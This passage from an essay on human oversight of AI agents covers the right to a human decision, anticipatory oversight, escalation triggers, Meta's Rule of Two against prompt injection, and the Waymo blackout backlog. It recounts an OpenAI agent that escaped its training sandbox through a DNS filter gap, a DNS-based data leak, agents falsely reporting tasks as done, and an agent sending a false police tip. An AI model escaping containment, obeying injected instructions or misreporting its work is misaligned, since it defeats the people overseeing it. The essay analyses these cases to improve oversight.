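Talking to a person isn't enough if that person has no power to change the decision. Crootof and colleagues mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can say only "that's all the computer will let me do". Baum and colleagues add that readable records don't help people who have no recognised right to complain, or who lack the time and money to do it. Software can't give people that right, time or money.

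European data protection law includes a version of the right to a human decision, and American law has been moving in the same direction. But Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. One argument for it is that letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object. In its strong form, this argument rules out even a perfect AI system, because the decision has to come from a human. In its weaker form, the argument is that people deserve a chance to tell their side and challenge the result, which a machine might be able to give them.

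How much this matters depends on who is affected. A large supplier probably doesn't care whether a person or a program rejected its invoice, as long as somebody fixes the mistake. A person facing prison has a much stronger claim to human review. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But where the data came from had a far larger effect, so replacing the machine with a person wouldn't remove the participants' main objection.

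Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose having humans review decisions only on appeal. This saves reviewers' attention for cases that somebody cares about, but it relies on the people affected knowing that they have a reason to appeal. Many of Michigan's claimants didn't see the questionnaires. If one in five wrongly refused suppliers appeals, and the bookkeeper corrects nine in ten of the mistakes appealed, 82% of the wrongful refusals remain. Appeals are even worse at catching wrongful payments, since a fraudster who gets paid has no reason to appeal.

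### Slowing things down

Human review slows a system down, which is sometimes useful. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring human approval for each trade. The delay itself would help, whatever the reviewer thought of the trade.

A timer can enforce a delay more reliably than a human reviewer. If the payment service holds every payment to a new bank account for 48 hours, no one can skip the wait, whereas a busy bookkeeper might approve the payment in two seconds. The delay built into The DAO worked this way. However, a timer also makes honest suppliers wait, and it prevents a loss only if somebody uses the time to investigate.

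### The case for deciding in advance

Some people want to move most human judgement to the design stage, even when lives are at stake. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues that last-minute approval is least reliable in combat, because people have little time, poor information and no way to reverse a mistake.

In Santoro's example, a report links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see one that may be carrying explosives or a family. They look at how it moves, when it appeared and what else is nearby. Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue.

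Santoro responds to the common objection that combat is too unpredictable for any model by arguing that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will probably overwhelm one exhausted person too. Military doctrine and law should also determine how to weigh a missed threat against the risk of killing civilians, so that individual soldiers don't each decide it differently under fire.

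This is a strong argument against last-second approval. It applies best when, as Santoro puts it, the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". The bookkeeper often knows something the agent doesn't, and she can take all afternoon to think. Consistency also has a drawback, because a badly designed model may misjudge every similar van, while a soldier who weighs the risks badly may misjudge only one.

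The argument applies to catching errors and judging cases, at least under time pressure. People would still give authorisation, but at an earlier stage, and Santoro still wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing. Responsibility extends to designers, buyers and commanders, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. That could help avoid moral crumple zones, but only if investigators look beyond the person nearest the accident.

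### AI judges

Capable AI models weaken any case for human review that rests on human competence. Claude Code's classifier stopped far more planted commands than people did. A model given a transcript of the phone call about the broken goods might well refuse the invoice that the gate would pay. Unlike the bookkeeper, it could also read every transcript before every payment.

Crootof's 2019 article opens with a reported Estonian project to have AI decide legal claims of up to 7,000 euros, starting with contract disputes. Software would analyse the documents and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was developing an AI judge, but the design shows how an AI system could have the competence to judge without having standing of its own. The system would do most of the judging, and its power to bind people would come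 from a legislature, which could take that power back.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed studies of AI tools that advise judges and found that the tools had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Because judges decided much as they would have without the tools, these studies provide little evidence of how well AI would decide alone.

AI judges could do much of the work of catching errors, judging new cases and hearing objections, and could also suggest better rules. But they can't give themselves authority, and if one makes a terrible decision, whoever put it in charge is still responsible for it. An AI judge is also a model-level safeguard, so a firm that replaces its bookkeeper with one is not using a hard constraint in her place.

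The table therefore separates what a fixed structure can do, using rules, limits, timers and logs, from what a capable AI model could add.

| Function | Can a fixed structure replace it? | What the structure can do | What a capable AI model could add | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing things down | Yes | Hold an action for a set time | Investigate during the delay | Decide how long to wait |
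| Catching errors | Partly | Catch errors that somebody has described | Find many others | Decide which errors matter most |
| Authorising actions | Partly | Apply permissions granted in advance | Grant exceptions within delegated limits | Grant and withdraw the authority |
| Hearing objections | Partly | Give a reason, keep a record, open an appeal | Consider the supplier's side | Hear challenges to the rules or to the AI system |
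| Judging unforeseen cases | No | Stop and escalate | Judge many of them | Judge cases where a human decision matters in itself |
| Revising rules | No | Adjust limits by a set formula | Draft and test better rules | Adopt the changes |
| Answering for outcomes | No | Preserve the evidence | Explain what happened | Accept responsibility and put things right |

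## Dividing the work between constraints and people

People can revise the rules and answer for outcomes without approving any payments, so the firm still has to decide when the bookkeeper should step in. Baum and colleagues suggest an approach they call anticipatory oversight, in which people do most of their work before an agent acts and after it has finished. While the agent is working, it would interrupt them only under conditions they had set in advance.

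### Setting the terms beforehand

The proposal responds to a problem with supervising agents while they work. In the research group example, the agent handles dozens of messages an hour, too many for the head of the group to approve one by one, and a review of overall patterns may come too late. Suppose the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to six people. Each asked for it and had a good reason to read it, but together the six copies spread confidential work further than the head of the group would have allowed.

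Baum and colleagues want her to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which for the invoice agent might look like this:

- **Purposes.** Pay valid invoices on time, and pay small suppliers first when cash is short.
- **Boundaries.** Pay only listed suppliers, and never more than 5,000 euros at once.
- **Considerations.** Where the rules don't settle a case, give weight to keeping long-standing suppliers.
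- **Escalation triggers.** Ask the bookkeeper if the agent is uncertain, the case is new, a lot is at stake, or the pattern of payments starts to drift.

The payment service can enforce the boundaries as hard constraints, while the model has to weigh the considerations. Baum and colleagues expect agents to need both.

The bookkeeper later checks the agent's actions against the agenda and revises the agenda. She might look at individual payments every evening and at long-term patterns every quarter. These reviews also teach people what they want. The head of the research group may realise how much she values supervising students only when she sees a week of refused meetings. Baum and colleagues therefore don't require the agenda to be complete at the start, but they want it to show which questions are still open.

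Managers already delegate to people this way, by setting goals first and assessing results later. But a manager can ask a new employee whether they understand why a rule matters, and clear up any misunderstanding in conversation. An AI agent can answer the same question fluently, but Baum and colleagues see no guarantee that the conversation will change how it behaves. They conclude that people must write down more for an agent than for an employee.

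### When the agenda fails

On their account, the person who sets the agenda owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, as in the student's case. She has something specific to defend, because the agenda records what she told the agent to protect. She can also reply that the harm was outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If no defence works, she can apologise.

Who else has to answer depends on where the process broke down. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures.

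| Failure | Example with the invoice agent | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention damaged goods | The bookkeeper |
| Translation | The agenda says to hold disputed invoices, but the software has no way to represent a dispute | The software provider |
| Compliance | The software has the rule, but the agent pays anyway | The software provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the bad payments in the log | The bookkeeper if she didn't read it, the provider if it was unreadable |

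This paperwork could create an illusion of control. A firm could write an impressive agenda, file the inspection reports for its auditors, and let the agent carry on as before. Baum and colleagues accept that this can happen and say that their requirements make such "oversight theatre" easier to recognise but do not prevent it.

Their own definition of control suggests testing whether the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does. If the bookkeeper moves small suppliers to the front of the queue and the order of payments stays the same, the agenda isn't controlling the agent. She should check the order of payments in the bank's records, since agents in one study that Baum and colleagues cite reported finishing tasks they hadn't.

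They also argue that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and current systems can't support it, firms should postpone using those agents. They read the evidence as showing that current systems probably can't. That is a demanding conclusion for a philosophical paper with no experiment, and they leave open how much inspection people can do before their attention fails.

### Has oversight gone or moved?

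Anticipatory oversight mostly changes when people exercise judgement. Baum and colleagues present it as a complement to intervening while the agent works, because the escalation triggers determine when a person must still intervene. It may greatly reduce the amount of human work, since one sentence in the agenda can cover thousands of payments.

But a decision made earlier can't take later information into account. If the phone call about the broken goods comes after the bookkeeper has written the agenda, approving the payment is her only chance to use what she heard before the money goes. If no trigger fires that day, the firm has given up that chance, and the agenda and the inspection don't fully make up for it.

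### When an agent should ask

The choice of triggers therefore matters a lot. Irreversibility is a natural one, and Singapore's governance framework for agents lists it separately, though Baum and colleagues don't. Software can often tell whether an action is reversible from the tool the agent is using, because a draft is easy to delete and a bank transfer is hard to recall. A firm can also make actions more reversible. If the payment service holds every transfer for 24 hours, the bookkeeper can cancel bad payments when she reads the evening log, so fewer transfers need her approval beforehand.

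High stakes are easy to detect when they can be read from a number. A gate can escalate payments above 1,000 euros and keep a running total to catch split payments. It is harder to detect the stakes of an email that might offend the firm's best supplier, because the email doesn't contain information about what the relationship is worth.

Novelty is the hardest to detect. A gate can flag the first payment to a supplier or an amount ten times larger than usual, but the invoice for the broken goods looks like every other invoice from that supplier.

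The fourth criterion is untrusted input, which the labels in systems such as FIDES can track.

The firm also has to decide how to combine these criteria. Suppose each applies to 5% of the agent's actions, independently of the others. If any one criterion is enough to escalate an action, the bookkeeper reviews 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of the agent's actions. If the gate escalates only when at least two apply, her share falls to about 1.4%, but actions that are risky in just one way go through without her review.

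### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines criteria of this kind to limit the damage from prompt injection. It concerns three properties:

- **A.** The agent can process untrustworthy input.
- **B.** The agent can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **C.** The agent can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session (a stretch of work that begins with an empty context). If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need some other reliable check.

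The reasoning is that a data thief needs a way in, something to steal and a way out. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email agent to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. The attack fails if the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, if it has no private messages to forward, or if it can write only to trusted recipients.

The invoice agent has all three properties, because it reads emails from anyone, sees the firm's prices and makes payments. The bookkeeper could approve every payment and reply. The firm could instead enforce the lists of permitted accounts and recipients outside the agent, which would restrict property C without needing her approval each time.

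An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session if it gives up some capabilities in exchange for others. Meta describes an agent that starts by using the internet without access to internal systems. A one-way switch then gives it that access and turns off its outside communication. The agent should also lose the power to edit internal records, because a hidden instruction it picked up online could otherwise make it corrupt them.

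The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to recognise an attack, because developers can check which properties an agent has before deploying it. But the rule protects the user's data better than it protects other people. Meta, for example, would let a research assistant read any website and fill in forms because it has little access to private data. Such an assistant could still send the police a false tip about a murder, as Claude did.

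Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agents' honest mistakes and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The second problem affects the rule itself, because human approval is one of the ways it permits a dangerous combination. For background tasks, where human approval may be "disruptive or ineffective", Meta is researching whether other AI agents could do the approving, which would make the last check a model-level safeguard.

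### What a review is worth

An invented example shows how much the choice of cases can matter. A company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are wrong, and each wrong action costs 500 euros unless somebody stops it. A review costs 2 euros of an employee's time. If reviewers look at *n* actions that contain *e* errors and catch a share *d* of those errors, then

net saving = 500 × *e* × *d* − 2 × *n*

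Suppose reviewers checking all 1,000 actions are so bored that they catch only 20% of the errors. They stop two bad actions, which saves 1,000 euros, but the reviews cost 2,000 euros, so the company would be better off without the reviews.

Now suppose a gate escalates 50 actions to the reviewers, including 8 of the 10 errors. With fewer cases and more time for each, the reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see. They save 3,600 euros at a cost of 100 euros.

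The table also includes a gate that picks 50 actions at random, to separate the two things that changed at once. Those 50 actions would contain an average of 0.5 errors a day.

| Actions reviewed | Daily net saving if reviewers catch 20% | Daily net saving if reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | −1,000 euros | 2,500 euros |
| 50 picked by a good gate | 700 euros | 3,500 euros |
| 50 picked at random | −50 euros | 125 euros |

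Even inattentive reviewers are worth paying if the gate is good, but excellent reviewers achieve very little if they see the wrong cases. The 90% figure is probably optimistic, since volunteers whom Hossain and colleagues gave their best summaries stopped about 76% of the unsafe requests. At that rate, the good gate would still save the company about 2,900 euros a day.

The assumption that the gate can find the errors is much more fragile. Suppose the company starts buying from abroad, and its agents begin paying import duty that the supplier has already paid, an error the gate's designers didn't foresee. If nine of the day's ten errors are duplicate duty payments and the gate escalates only the tenth error, the net saving drops to 350 euros, and the nine unseen errors cost 4,500. The reviewers' record would look as good as before, because they would still catch 90% of the errors that reach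 them.

The company could find out by having someone check a random 20 of the other 950 actions each day, at a cost of 40 euros. On ordinary days those 950 contain two errors, so the checks would find one about every 26 days, which doesn't cover their cost. But once the duty problem starts, they would find a case within about six days on average. The company could then add a rule for import duty, which might save thousands of euros a day. This is the kind of inspection and revision Baum and colleagues have in mind, and most of its value comes from improving the gate.

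An AI model can also choose which cases people review. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitor that reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents. Over five months it passed about 1,000 conversations to people, or roughly seven a day, which is few enough to read carefully. But a low number of escalations is good news only if the monitor isn't missing much, and you can't tell that from the number alone.

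### Too many questions at once

Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing human checkpoints into an application's specification, alongside its agents, tools and data sources. The work pauses at each checkpoint until a person gives permission or supplies missing information, so someone has to be available to respond.

Waymo's driverless taxis show what can happen when people can't answer an agent's requests quickly enough. The taxis escalate difficult cases to people much as software agents do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off the traffic lights in about a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested confirmation that a backlog built up. Some then waited in streets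 that were already jammed.

According to a hearing summary by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

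A queue like this grows quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten operators can each answer one request a minute, and that four requests usually arrive each minute. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait half an hour. Waymo wouldn't tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could handle.

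Asking about one dark signal was reasonable, and Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages. But a trigger based on novelty tends to fire for many cases at once, because a single event can make them all unusual. The company with 50 escalations a day could have the same problem if its bank changed the format of account numbers and all 1,000 payments looked new.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross "more decisively". It also told the hearing that it had improved its hotline training and introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency. If the cars ask less often, the queue should be shorter, but people will also check fewer crossings. Judging by the 7,000 crossings, the cars usually manage well, though some of those crossings may have gone well because a person confirmed them.

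### An alert that didn't stop the agent

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes almost the opposite failure, based on OpenAI's incident report. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to a chatbot outside the company. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) traces the gap to the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The ping trick in Claude Code also used DNS lookups to get data out.

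The monitoring worked well. It raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

Only one alert needed an answer here, and someone saw it almost immediately. A shorter queue or a more attentive reviewer would not have fixed the broken automatic stop. People may also act less urgently when they expect an automatic stop, although OpenAI's staff may have had other reasons for the delay. In June the alert had reached people who decided that the test could continue, so the company had now seen the handover fail once because of human judgement and once because of the software.

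One remedy is a second stop that doesn't depend on the first. For example, a separate program could cut a run's network connection if an alert was still open after five minutes. Someone would have to test it regularly, since a stop that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. An executive order that California's governor signed two days before the incident directs state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

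Experts whom Stan cites doubt that a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world. Engineers design these centres to keep running when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them. OpenAI had the easier job of stopping one training run on its own systems. It has since paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and says it won't resume training the model involved.

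### What to do while nobody answers

Designers have to decide what an agent does when it asks a question and gets no reply. If the agent must wait for an answer before acting, the system fails closed. Failing closed was the right choice for OpenAI's training run, since stopping it would have wasted little besides computing time. It also suits a payment to a new bank account, because an honest supplier can usually wait another day.

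A car that stops in front of an ambulance also fails closed, in a sense, but stopping there is dangerous. The car needs a safe action it can take without permission, such as pulling over. Waymo eventually told its whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. The cars could still move, but they no longer carried passengers through the affected area.

Office agents can also keep working with reduced authority. Suppose the bookkeeper is ill for two days. The invoice agent could go on matching invoices and drafting replies, but pay only long-standing suppliers, up to a total of 1,000 euros a day. The most it could lose through bad payments is 2,000 euros. If paying these suppliers on time saves the firm 800 euros in late fees, reduced authority is better on average than stopping all payments, as long as the chance of losing the full 2,000 euros is below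 40%.

The firm has to set these limits before anyone falls ill, and the payment service has to enforce them. Otherwise an agent under pressure to finish its work might decide for itself how much authority it still has. An unanswered request should never count as approval, because an attacker could then get a payment through by flooding the bookkeeper with questions.

Attackers may also try to exploit reduced authority by overloading the bookkeeper so that the agent starts paying small sums without asking. The daily limit therefore has to be an amount the firm can afford to lose. The agent shouldn't get its full powers back automatically when the queue clears. The bookkeeper can restore them once she has returned and checked what the agent paid while she was away.
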